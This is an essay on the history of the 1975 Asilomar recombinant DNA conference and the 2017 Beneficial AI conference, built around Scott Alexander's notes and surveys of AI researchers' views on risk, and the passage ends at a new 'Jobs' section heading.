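# Scott Alexander's report on the 2017 Asilomar AI conference and its 1975 precedent

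## The 1975 conference on recombinant DNA and its use as a model for AI before 2017

In January 2017 the blogger Scott Alexander attended a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, and in February he published ten observations about it. The first was that AI safety research, work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, had become respectable. Biologists had met in the same place in February 1975 to write safety rules for their own experiments, and people who argue that scientists can govern a risky technology themselves still cite that meeting.

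### From one experiment to a moratorium

The 1975 conference originated in an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing in 1971. Berg wanted to find out whether SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. His laboratory planned to join the virus's DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms is called recombinant DNA. Janet Mertz, one of Berg's graduate students, meant to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut.

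Mertz described the plan that June at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. As Donald Fredrickson (1991) summarizes the call in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Pollack's concern was that SV40 makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and Berg was about to put its genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that grows in people's guts. Berg consulted colleagues and put off that step in the autumn.

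Accounts differ on whether Berg had planned to put the hybrid in bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he never had. But Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, drew on a 1977 interview with Mertz and found that the purpose of her project was to copy SV40 genes in *E. coli*. By the time of the course, Mertz had already put the plasmid, without the virus, back into the bacterium. Yi's evidence seems stronger.

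Nobody knew how dangerous SV40 was to people. Many had already received it in contaminated early polio vaccine. In January 1973 Berg gathered about 100 scientists at Asilomar for a first, smaller meeting on tumour viruses, and they found no sign of increased cancer among the vaccinated. Fredrickson writes that Berg chose the site because Stanford scientists had long liked it.

At a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, reported that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had spliced together two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and inserted the result into *E. coli*. The enzyme they used to cut the DNA made splicing easy because it left "sticky" ends that would join to any other DNA cut the same way. Two listeners asked for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, those still present voted to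 write to the US National Academy of Sciences. The chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, published the letter in *Science*, conceding that nobody had yet established a hazard.

The Academy turned to Berg, who convened a handful of colleagues for one day in April 1974. The letter that came out of it appeared that July over eleven names. Baltimore (2017), in *Asilomar*, a set of slides by one of the signatories, the biologist David Baltimore, reproduces its text. Berg's committee asked scientists throughout the world to hold off voluntarily from two types of experiment until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading:

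- giving bacteria genes for toxins or for antibiotic resistance that such bacteria did not already carry;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as plasmids.

Berg's own experiment fell under the second. The committee also urged caution in joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA and called for an international meeting early in 1975. It asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee. The signatories acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that their recommendations would hold back worthwhile experiments.

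This was a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt, and no one had the power to enforce it. The usual account is that every laboratory complied, but Baltimore says that all did except those in the Soviet Union.

### Four days in February 1975

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media. The often-cited figure of about 140 is close to the number without the press. Most participants were biologists, invited because they did recombinant DNA research, planned to do it or knew something about its hazards. Baltimore told the participants at the opening that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

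For two days agreement looked unlikely. On the Tuesday, a panel on plasmids presented a long and restrictive scheme. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, feared that it would become legislation. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the moratorium to end without such rules. Agreement began to look possible that afternoon, when Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, pressed for a new kind of containment. Containment had so far meant physical barriers such as sealed rooms and filtered air. Brenner argued for biological containment as well, using hosts and carriers too weak to survive if they escaped. Some of the virus specialists worked late and by morning had designed a safer carrier on paper.

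On Wednesday evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, told the scientists what a court might do to them if somebody fell ill, and suggested in passing that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their work. The organisers then stayed up drafting a statement. On Thursday morning, with a noon deadline, Brenner forced a vote on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over," which passed overwhelmingly. Four or five people, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen, voted against the statement as a whole. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing the final wording.

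### How the rules worked

The organisers published the result that June as the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Its principle was to match the containment of each experiment to its estimated risk. There were four levels of containment, each adding to the one before.

| Level | Kind of experiment | Main precautions added |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards well understood and expected to be slight | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection |
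| Low | New types of organism, with no sign that they would be more harmful, harder to treat or ecologically different | No pipetting by mouth; staff-only access; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | A real chance of an organism that causes disease or ecological disruption | Gloves; air pressure below that outside; only enfeebled hosts and carriers |
| High | Possible harm severe | Air locks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air; rigorously tested hosts and carriers |

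The conference placed some experiments beyond the fourth level and said that nobody should do them yet. These were copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful.

Berg's abandoned experiment shows how the grading worked. The 1974 letter had ruled it out altogether, but the 1975 rules permitted it in principle, because SV40 was not one of the dangerous pathogens on the deferred list and its DNA held no toxin gene. The precautions depended on the source of the DNA. For DNA from an animal virus joined to a bacterial carrier and grown in bacteria, the rules required a moderate-risk laboratory and a host and carrier with "demonstrably restricted" growth outside it. Such strains were still in preparation in February 1975, so Berg would have had to wait for them. A researcher who had purified a stretch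 of tumour-virus DNA and shown that it did not turn cells cancerous could instead use an existing carrier in the same moderate-risk laboratory, and move to a low-risk one when safer strains arrived.

The NIH advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended. The permanent guidelines took another sixteen months. The *Chronology of Major Events Associated with Formulation of Policy on Recombinant DNA* records three competing drafts and many letters about one of them, most complaining that it was too lax. Fredrickson, who had meanwhile become director of NIH, issued the final guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the rules the scientists had agreed on at Asilomar, as NIH (1976) announced. They also graded physical and biological containment separately, with physical levels P1 to P4 and biological levels EK1 to EK3. At EK2,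 only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

The NIH guidelines were not law. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the first version applied only to research that NIH funded, though other federal agencies later agreed to impose the guidelines on their own grantees. The penalty for violations was loss of funding. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed (National Library of Medicine, *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*). In January 1979 NIH began to relax the guidelines because the experiments had harmed no one.

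### Foresight or self-protection?

Admirers of the conference see a group of scientists who noticed a possible danger in their own work, stopped, and started again only with precautions in place. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) cite the history of the first NIH guidelines as evidence that researchers can govern themselves by making the rules that will bind them. Baltimore now thinks the guidelines were too strict at first, but argues that scientists could loosen them step by step because they were not law.

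Yi names Sheldon Krimsky, Charles Weiner and Benjamin Hurlbut among the critics, who object to what the organisers excluded. Baltimore announced at the opening that the meeting would not discuss biological weapons or human genetic engineering. Berg later explained that the participants had no control over germ warfare and did better to stick to the immediate problem. Science for the People, an activist group, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The organisers handed out copies, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

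Commerce was also missing from the conference, although Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. The inventors, Cohen and Boyer, had both signed the letter asking for the moratorium, and Berg knew about the application. Boyer founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi cites the race to make insulin in bacteria, in which a San Francisco team broke the new rules, as a sign of how little the rules restrained researchers once money was at stake.

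Michael Rogers, a journalist who covered the conference, recalls in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI* (2023) an unspoken fear that Congress would write heavier rules if the scientists did not write their own. That fear was surely real, but it cannot explain how the affair began. Pollack's call and the 1973 vote came while the argument was still confined to molecular biologists, and the people raising the alarm were risking their own field's freedom. The fear explains the conference's last night much better. Fredrickson, who was not hostile to the scientists, writes that listening to the lawyers strengthened their resolve to close ranks.

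The conference also did not keep outsiders away for long. Years of hearings, town meetings and lawsuits followed, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up its own committee to review experiments. The complaint about exclusion is harder to answer than the one about motive, and Baltimore has partly conceded it. He now holds that questions such as gene editing are not for scientists alone and that more of the public should take part in discussing them.

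### AI researchers take up the precedent

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its members split into three groups, which covered long-term fears about loss of control, nearer-term problems such as privacy and criminal misuse, and ethics and law. They met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. A group photograph on AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* page shows nineteen people.

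The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that they chose the site mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but also for its symbolic association with the 1975 conference. They shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility and hoped to write a report as crisp and readable as the 1975 one. But they added that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had faced a sudden breakthrough with a moratorium in force, whereas AI had progressed gracefully and, as its own researchers admitted, rather disappointingly.

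The outcome was nearly the reverse of 1975. AAAI had asked the panel to consider whether research guidelines would be worthwhile, and the interim report proposes none. Most panelists doubted that AI would run out of control or that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. They did want more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and they wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. Scientists working on recombinant DNA had raised the alarm themselves in 1974, whereas the AI researchers in 2009 were trying to calm alarm that came from outside their field.

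About five years later, Bart Selman reported in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, chiefly because machines were at last learning to see and hear. He still thought the biologists' approach would transfer badly to AI. Their experiments had posed immediate physical risks, which physical containment could largely address. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but it would be much harder to restrict the underlying techniques, which are also used to drive cars and trade shares. Selman preferred to build safeguards into the systems themselves. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces that much longer study of AI's effects back to the panel.

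The most thorough comparison from before 2017 is Katja Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Grace asked how similar the 1975 conference was to then-current preparations for AI, how far it had succeeded, and what else those preparing for AI could learn from it. Grace read the primary and secondary literature and interviewed Berg, Baltimore and the geneticist George Church. Grace also compared the conference against six features that make AI safety work look unlikely to succeed, which came from a fourth interview, with Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell. A past effort that shared these features and still went well would be some reason for optimism. MIRI noted on publication that nobody had separately vetted the conclusions.

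Grace found a fair match on four of the features. The risk was new, though less so than AI's, since gloves and quarantine work on an artificial germ much as they do on a natural one. Judging the risk meant speculating across several disciplines. Apart from generally improving laboratory safety, the precautions were of little use unless the danger was real. There was little chance to learn by trial and error, because an escaped pathogen is hard to contain.

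The cases differ in the other two features, support among scientists and timing. The 1974 signatories were among the most eminent people in their field, and three of the five organisers of the conference won Nobel prizes. By contrast, Grace observed in 2015 that AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk. Alexander's first observation, less than two years later, was about the same issue. Grace found the widest gap in timing. People working on AI safety were preparing for events they expected fifteen or more years ahead, while the biologists were dealing with experiments they wanted to do that spring. Baltimore told Grace that the biologists had spent little time on dangers even five years off.

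Grace is cautious about calling the conference a success. Participants kept the moratorium and followed the guidelines, but the danger turned out to be close to non-existent, so the precautions were never really tested. Grace argues that their value would have depended on the organism, using an example in which organisms escape about once a month and good procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. The procedures would halve the problem if the organism caused a brief stomach ache, but would only delay the disaster by a month if it could destroy civilisation. The "safe" *E. coli* strain also proved hardier than its makers believed.

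Grace was struck by how much informal pressure achieved, since one phone call delayed an experiment and one letter paused work in the field. But Grace also listed circumstances that had helped, several of them particular to 1975. Public funders paid for most of the research and could make the guidelines a condition of a grant, few companies were involved yet, and the field was small. Grace reports that the astronomer Martin Rees suspected fiercer competition and commercial pressure would make such a voluntary consensus harder to reach today.

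## The January 2017 conference and how far it copied 1975

Grace and Rees both attended Beneficial AI, a conference held at Asilomar in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and four others had started in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, organised it. The conference produced 23 principles for AI. The choice of Asilomar suggests, but does not prove, that FLI was also trying to repeat the 1975 conference.

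### A sequel to Puerto Rico

FLI presented the meeting as a sequel to a conference it had held in Puerto Rico in January 2015 (Conn, 2017, *Beneficial AI 2017*). Tegmark (2017) describes the Puerto Rico meeting in an epilogue to *Life 3.0* that he was writing on the flight home from Asilomar. FLI had wanted AI researchers to stop arguing about how worried to be and to agree on research they could start at once. It kept journalists out and forbade participants to reveal who had said what. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, promised $10 million for AI safety research. About 300 teams applied for a total of about $100 million, and reviewers chose 37.

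The grant holders presented their work at a workshop on 4 and 5 January 2017, just before the main conference. They spoke about how machines might learn human values, how to verify that a system behaves as intended, and how to govern AI. One panel discussed what could go wrong with an AI as capable as a person, and another discussed whether anyone would ever build one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, joked that the meetings had become boring, so FLI had clearly succeeded in establishing a research field.

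The main conference opened that evening and ended at lunchtime on Sunday 8 January. Friday was largely about economics, especially how to automate work without leaving people short of income or purpose. On Saturday morning the speakers discussed how to create human-level AI, and in the afternoon they discussed superintelligence, an AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Sunday morning was for law, policy and ethics.

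Several speakers now run the leading AI companies. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind sat with Musk on a nine-person panel about superintelligence. Tegmark reports that all nine thought somebody would probably build it. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic, discussed what technical research could do about the risks. Sam Altman of OpenAI was on a panel about AI and law.

FLI's group photograph and its list of people missing from it include nearly 160 people, about as many as attended in 1975. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, a critical comparison of the two meetings, put the attendance at more than 1,000, perhaps because they confused the participants with the people who later signed the principles. Reporters attended the 1975 conference, but the 2017 participants had a "FrieNDA", a friendly promise of confidentiality. FLI posted talks only if the speaker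 agreed, though it expected to post almost everything.

### From a long list to 23 principles

The drafting began well before the conference. The US government, Stanford University, the engineers' association IEEE and dozens of other organizations had published reports or position papers on AI. Lucas Perry of FLI read everything FLI could find and extracted the opinions. Over a series of long calls, the FLI team merged similar opinions, cut the bureaucratic wording and added views that influential people had expressed only in talks. A month before the conference, FLI sent the list to the participants, asked what they would change, and revised it heavily.

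At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles that interested them most. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the groups wrote new principles, improved old ones and, in several cases, produced rival versions of the same one. The institute then polled all the participants on every version and kept only those that at least 90% supported. Some principles got more than 97% support. Others were dropped at the last minute, including a few of Tegmark's favourites. If everyone present voted, about sixteen objectors could remove a principle.

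This left less time for argument than the biologists had. The programme allowed four hours for small-group sessions, two on Friday and two on Saturday. The organisers' framing also carried over into the principles. The second principle, on research funding, lists four questions that deserve money, three of them lightly edited from FLI's programme.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) come in three groups. Five principles are about research, including Race Avoidance: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on ..." Thirteen are about ethics and values, and cover topics such as privacy, human control, the sharing of wealth and explanations for automated decisions in court. One of these thirteen is "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided."

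The last five principles concern the longer term. Under Capability Caution, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because experts have not reached a consensus. Under Importance, people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources to match the "profound change in the history of life on Earth" it might bring. Another principle calls for "strict safety and control measures" on systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves. The final principle would allow superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, not of one state or organisation.

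Most of the principles are easy to agree with, and people agreed for different reasons. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed them although Capability Caution bothered him, because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job loss, or about a terrorist with an AI system. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville also signed, and took the same principle to mean that researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of FLI's founders, thought this looseness was useful. He told Gizmodo he hoped people would interpret the goal of "beneficial" intelligence in many ways, as long as developers thought about the consequences of their tools.

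Blue and Hogan are more critical of the wording. They point out, for instance, that the principle on personal privacy gives people rights over the data they generate but not over the data that others collect about them.

Tegmark insists that many of the principles have "real teeth", and suggests negating them to see this. Anyone who declares superintelligence impossible contradicts Capability Caution, and anyone who calls research on existential risk a waste contradicts the principle on risks. He is right, and adopting such principles was significant in 2017. Tegmark is sure that nobody could have got them adopted in Puerto Rico, where the scariest word in the open letter was "pitfalls". But both of his examples are opinions, and it is much harder to name something an AI company was doing in January 2017 that the principles would have required it to stop.

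FLI also describes the principles more boldly than it once did. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers hoped to provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". FLI has since rewritten its account of the process and now counts the principles among the most influential of their kind.

### How deliberate was the echo?

On 30 January 2017, the journalist Boyle noted in *Should we hook up AI to our brains?* that the AI researchers had met where a famous 1975 meeting had tried to define the limits of biotechnology. Blue and Hogan go further and argue that FLI drew on the 1975 conference as a model.

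There is decent circumstantial evidence that the organisers had 1975 in mind. Horvitz and Selman, who had written in 2009 that they chose Asilomar partly for its association with the biologists, both sat on the seven-person scientific committee for 2017. FLI introduced each as a co-chair of the 2009 panel. Grace, who had written a report on the 1975 conference, spoke at the workshop. George Church, whom Grace had interviewed for that report, was an adviser to FLI, according to Blue and Hogan.

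The name may matter too. FLI had called its Puerto Rico letter "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", but it named the 2017 principles after the conference venue. Blue and Hogan describe "Asilomar" as shorthand for responsible self-regulation by scientists, and by 2017 others had already used the model for climate engineering and human gene editing.

FLI itself, however, does not mention 1975 in the programme, the newsletter that announced the principles or its current account of the drafting. Tegmark's omission is the most telling, because his long, personal epilogue includes details as minor as the sushi that FLI's founders ate but does not mention the biologists. He calls the conference "the Puerto Rico sequel". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the participating institutes, also called it that in *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI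 2017 Conference* (2017). Blue and Hogan quote no organiser who claimed to be following 1975.

The two meetings shared a site, and at least two of the 2017 organisers knew its history and had used it before. It is plausible to infer that FLI chose the site because of that history, but nothing in FLI's written accounts supports this. FLI may simply have chosen Asilomar because it is a pleasant place for a conference, and even in 2009 the chairs had put the symbolism second. If FLI had set out to copy 1975, it would also have had good reason to say so, since most scientists would have found the comparison flattering.

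### The two designs compared

Whatever the organisers had in mind, they borrowed little from the way the 1975 conference worked.

| | 1975 conference | 2017 conference |
|---|---|---|
| Who attended | Mostly biologists who did the research or knew its hazards, a few lawyers, and the press | AI researchers, company heads, economists, lawyers, philosophers and campaigners |
| What was at stake | Whether particular experiments could resume, and how | The direction of a whole field, including systems that nobody could yet build |
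| Moratorium in force? | Yes, since July 1974 | No |
| Output | Four levels of containment matched to kinds of experiment, and a list of experiments to defer | 23 general principles, most of them one sentence long |
| Who could enforce it | Nobody at first; later NIH, through its grants | Nobody |

The moratorium accounts for much of the difference. By February 1975 the biologists had stopped some of their work and wanted to start again, so a failure to agree would have kept those experiments on hold. Vague principles would not have helped them either, because researchers needed to know which kind of laboratory each experiment required. The AI researchers could have carried on as before without any agreement. FLI did call for a pause, as Blue and Hogan note, but not until March 2023, six years after the principles.

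Blue and Hogan also argue that wealthy people and institutions with a financial interest in AI ran the 2017 conference, whereas publicly funded scientists led the one in 1975. They cite Berg's 2008 warning that once company scientists dominate a field, it is too late for this kind of self-governance. At a reunion in 2000, participants, including many of the 1975 organisers, had already concluded that the original model no longer suited biotechnology because opinion had become too polarised and commercial interests too strong.

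The point about money is fair when applied to the best-known guests. Musk helped pay for the conference and had also helped launch OpenAI. But the speakers also included Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, who had no such stake. The 1975 conference also involved commercial interests, given Stanford's patent application.

Blue and Hogan are less convincing when they describe the 2017 conference as an exercise in doomsday speculation. Superintelligence took up one afternoon of the main programme, and only five of the 23 principles are about the longer term. FLI's agenda was broader than that of the biologists, who had refused to discuss weapons or human genetic engineering. FLI held sessions on jobs and international treaties, and the participants addressed weapons in the principles.

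Blue and Hogan have a better case about who was missing. They name several leading critics of the AI industry who were not there, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble. They also list Meredith Whittaker as absent, but she is in the group photograph. Kate Crawford, another well-known critic, spoke on the panel about law. Still, inviting a few critics did not give the wider public any say in the agenda, and in that respect the 2017 conference resembled the one in 1975.

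### Objections from Stilgoe and Maynard, and Lin's reply

Andrew Maynard, a participant who studies risk at Arizona State University, had raised this problem years earlier. In February 2017, he and Jack Stilgoe, who works on science policy at University College London, criticised the conference. They developed their views that November on the Future of Life Institute's own podcast, in the episode *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017).

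Stilgoe argued that when scientists gather to assess a risk, they tend to describe it in a way that calls for a technical solution. In discussions of superintelligence, the answer is therefore usually "more AI not less AI", with engineers supplying it while politicians look on. Stilgoe wanted innovators to share control over the direction of technology, and he wanted people to treat the question as political. He made one exception for the campaign against autonomous weapons, whose supporters understood that action had to come from those in charge of armed forces.

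The principles fit this description fairly well. Only one of the 23 mentions policy-makers, in a call for "constructive and healthy exchange" between them and AI researchers, and none includes a call for governments to regulate.

Maynard's main objection was that it made no sense to spend millions of dollars on a hypothetical problem with superintelligence at the expense of nearer problems, such as biased algorithms and automated decisions that leave people out. Stilgoe agreed that the balance had tipped much too far towards speculative problems. Neither gave figures, and the sums were small by the industry's standards. Musk's $10 million was to last several years, whereas Google had paid about $650 million for DeepMind alone. Nine years later, with AI agents doing part of the research at the leading laboratories, the longer-term principles also look less speculative than they did to Maynard.

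Maynard was more persuasive about secrecy. Some technologists had told him privately that they were very worried about where AI was heading, but were convinced they could fix the problems without telling anyone. They feared a worried public would get in the way of their research. Maynard replied that most people take little notice of new technologies, and that if they do object, it is better to find out early. People get angry when they learn later that somebody hid a danger from them. The biologists of 1974, by contrast, had published their fears in a letter before they met.

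The philosopher Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, took part in the conference and defended the result. He told Gizmodo that people who demand the "fangs of law" underestimate what norms can do. The United States never signed the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, but Lin said it had abided by the treaty "so far" because breaking such a strong norm would be too politically damaging.

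The landmine example shows that a norm can work without a law, but everyone can tell whether an army has laid mines, and the Asilomar AI Principles lacked such a clear test. Nobody could say as confidently that a laboratory had failed to pursue beneficial intelligence, or had fallen short of safety standards that did not yet exist.

Lin saw much of this himself. In April 2017 he told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that he had signed because FLI had pooled the existing lists and picked the best of them, a kind of "meta-analysis", rather than just adding another list. But he also questioned the wording of several principles. He asked who was supposed to benefit from "beneficial" AI, and what it meant for precautions to be "commensurate" with an extremely unlikely catastrophe. He had also noticed that people at Asilomar talked a great deal about aligning AI with human values but very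 little about which values.

Lin told Conn that norms were "much better than nothing", but that anyone who relied on them as the main defence would run into trouble. He thought AI would be especially hard to govern through norms because it had no real profession. Doctors, lawyers and architects need training and a licence, and they have professional codes of ethics. Anyone who could write code could work on AI, whether at Google or at home.

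## What Scott Alexander reported in February 2017

Scott Alexander is the pen name of a psychiatrist who at the time wrote the popular blog Slate Star Codex. When FLI invited him, he protested that he had never programmed anything more complicated than "HELLO WORLD". The organisers assured him they wanted people from many fields, because the topics would range from unemployment to drones to superintelligence. He shared a car from San Francisco airport with two computer science professors, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and a UN chemical weapons inspector.

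Alexander published *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* on 6 February 2017 as a list of ten impressions. He names few speakers because the conference discouraged participants from reporting who had said what. He didn't even name the Harvard philosophy professor who led his discussion table, for whom he had only praise. One reader asked what harm a name could have done, and another replied that making exceptions to a sensible policy is a bad habit. That may be so, but the policy also makes the post hard to check, since most of what Alexander attributes to "economists" or "technical people" has no name attached.

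### The coming-out party

Alexander's first point is that the conference was partly a "coming-out party" for AI safety research. In one especially popular talk, the speaker called for an end to the taboo around the field and mentioned a postdoc who had hidden his AI safety work from his professor. The postdoc later learned that the professor was also studying it in secret.

Both of them thought the research was worth doing but kept quiet because they expected other people to disapprove. Nobody else spoke up, so they had no reason to think otherwise. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can keep a whole field silent.

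A frank conversation would have solved the problem only for those two. Even a confidential poll, with the results sent to every researcher, might not have been enough. The postdoc would have learned that many colleagues approved, but not whether they had read the results too, or whether a hiring committee would still find the subject embarrassing. But when a prestigious researcher tells a full room that the taboo should end, and the audience applauds, everyone hears it and sees everyone else hearing it. The approval is then common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Anyone who was there can raise the subject with the others at much less risk.

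People first needed an excuse to attend. Alexander describes, with some exaggeration, how FLI gave them one by placing an afternoon on superintelligence between respectable topics such as biased algorithms and autonomous weapons. Participants could tell their friends they had come to hear about Go players losing their jobs to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The guests included eminent researchers who had publicly doubted that superintelligence was a concern. They also heard people talk about the lucrative grants they had won, and so learned that the subject could support a career.

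Alexander cautioned that the conference created common knowledge that everyone valued this research "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Nobody can know something false, so if there was no real agreement, the conference produced only a shared belief that there was. Applause is weak evidence of what people think. A sceptic might clap out of politeness and assume everyone else was clapping out of conviction, and then the doubters would now be the ones keeping quiet.

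### How much agreement was there?

Dan Weld signed the principles despite his doubts about Capability Caution. In May 2016 he had published a column on what he considered the real threat from AI. His department at the University of Washington summarised it as saying that people need not fear that AI systems will turn against humanity, because "computers have no hidden goals or secret motivations" (UW CSE, 2016). After the conference he still called that fear a distraction from bigger and nearer problems, even though his signature made him look like part of a consensus on superintelligence.

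Other signers gave the Future of Life Institute different reasons for caring about the principles. Anca Dragan of Berkeley chose value alignment, because robots will "just try to optimize whatever we tell them to do". Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal was concerned about irresponsible or malicious people, and thought a more equal society would reduce the danger. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales worried about the "stupid AI" that armies were already preparing to use.

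The conference participants were also a selected group, and the views of such a group can differ widely from those of the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper about an event at Harvard, reports that before the event the typical audience member put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe at around 50%. The median among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%.

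Surveys of researchers are therefore better evidence than a conference. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and got 352 responses in May and June 2016, seven months before Asilomar. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and only 12% wanted less. The survey was confidential, so respondents had little reason to hide their views. The results fit the story of the postdoc and the professor well, because far more researchers were sympathetic than hostile, whatever they said in public.

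It also means that the conference did not create the support, and it did not start the research either. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications and found that activity had risen significantly since 2015. The conference could have changed how safe people felt talking about the subject, but nobody seems to have measured that. Some of the stigma survived. In an essay for the newsletter *AI Matters*, Rahtz (2017) was more worried about the connotations AI risk research was acquiring than about any immediate need for it.

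Support for giving AI safety more priority grew in the following years. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of the machine-learning researchers surveyed held this view, though it cautions that its definition of safety differed from the 2016 survey's. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023 on nearly the same question as in 2016.

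The same researchers were less convinced by the worry behind the superintelligence sessions. Grace and colleagues summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI would do literally what people told it to rather than what they meant. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. Fifty-five percent thought concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

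In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, including Jack Stilgoe, who had criticised the conference in 2017, object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction. They say this treats researchers as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. In the summer of 2024 they instead asked more than 4,000 researchers what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment and control, compared with 7% for jobs and 11% for malicious use. This is strong evidence that extinction is not most researchers' main worry. But it doesn't show how many take the risk seriously, since someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity may still worry more about fake news.

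Researchers may have become more worried since then. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of progress would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one and 39% a faster one. The questions were different, so the size of any shift is uncertain.

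Alexander's caveat was apt. Many researchers wanted more safety research, and more of them do now, but far fewer agreed that superintelligence was the reason.

The taboo has largely gone. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a public statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. But people may still tone down what they say. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Another Anthropic researcher then put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News'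 *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The postdoc in the story would have found it hard to imagine saying this in public.

The forum post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes using the same mechanism. Researchers at the leading laboratories would pledge to walk out together once a set condition is met, and an indicator would show them how close they are to it.

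### Jobs

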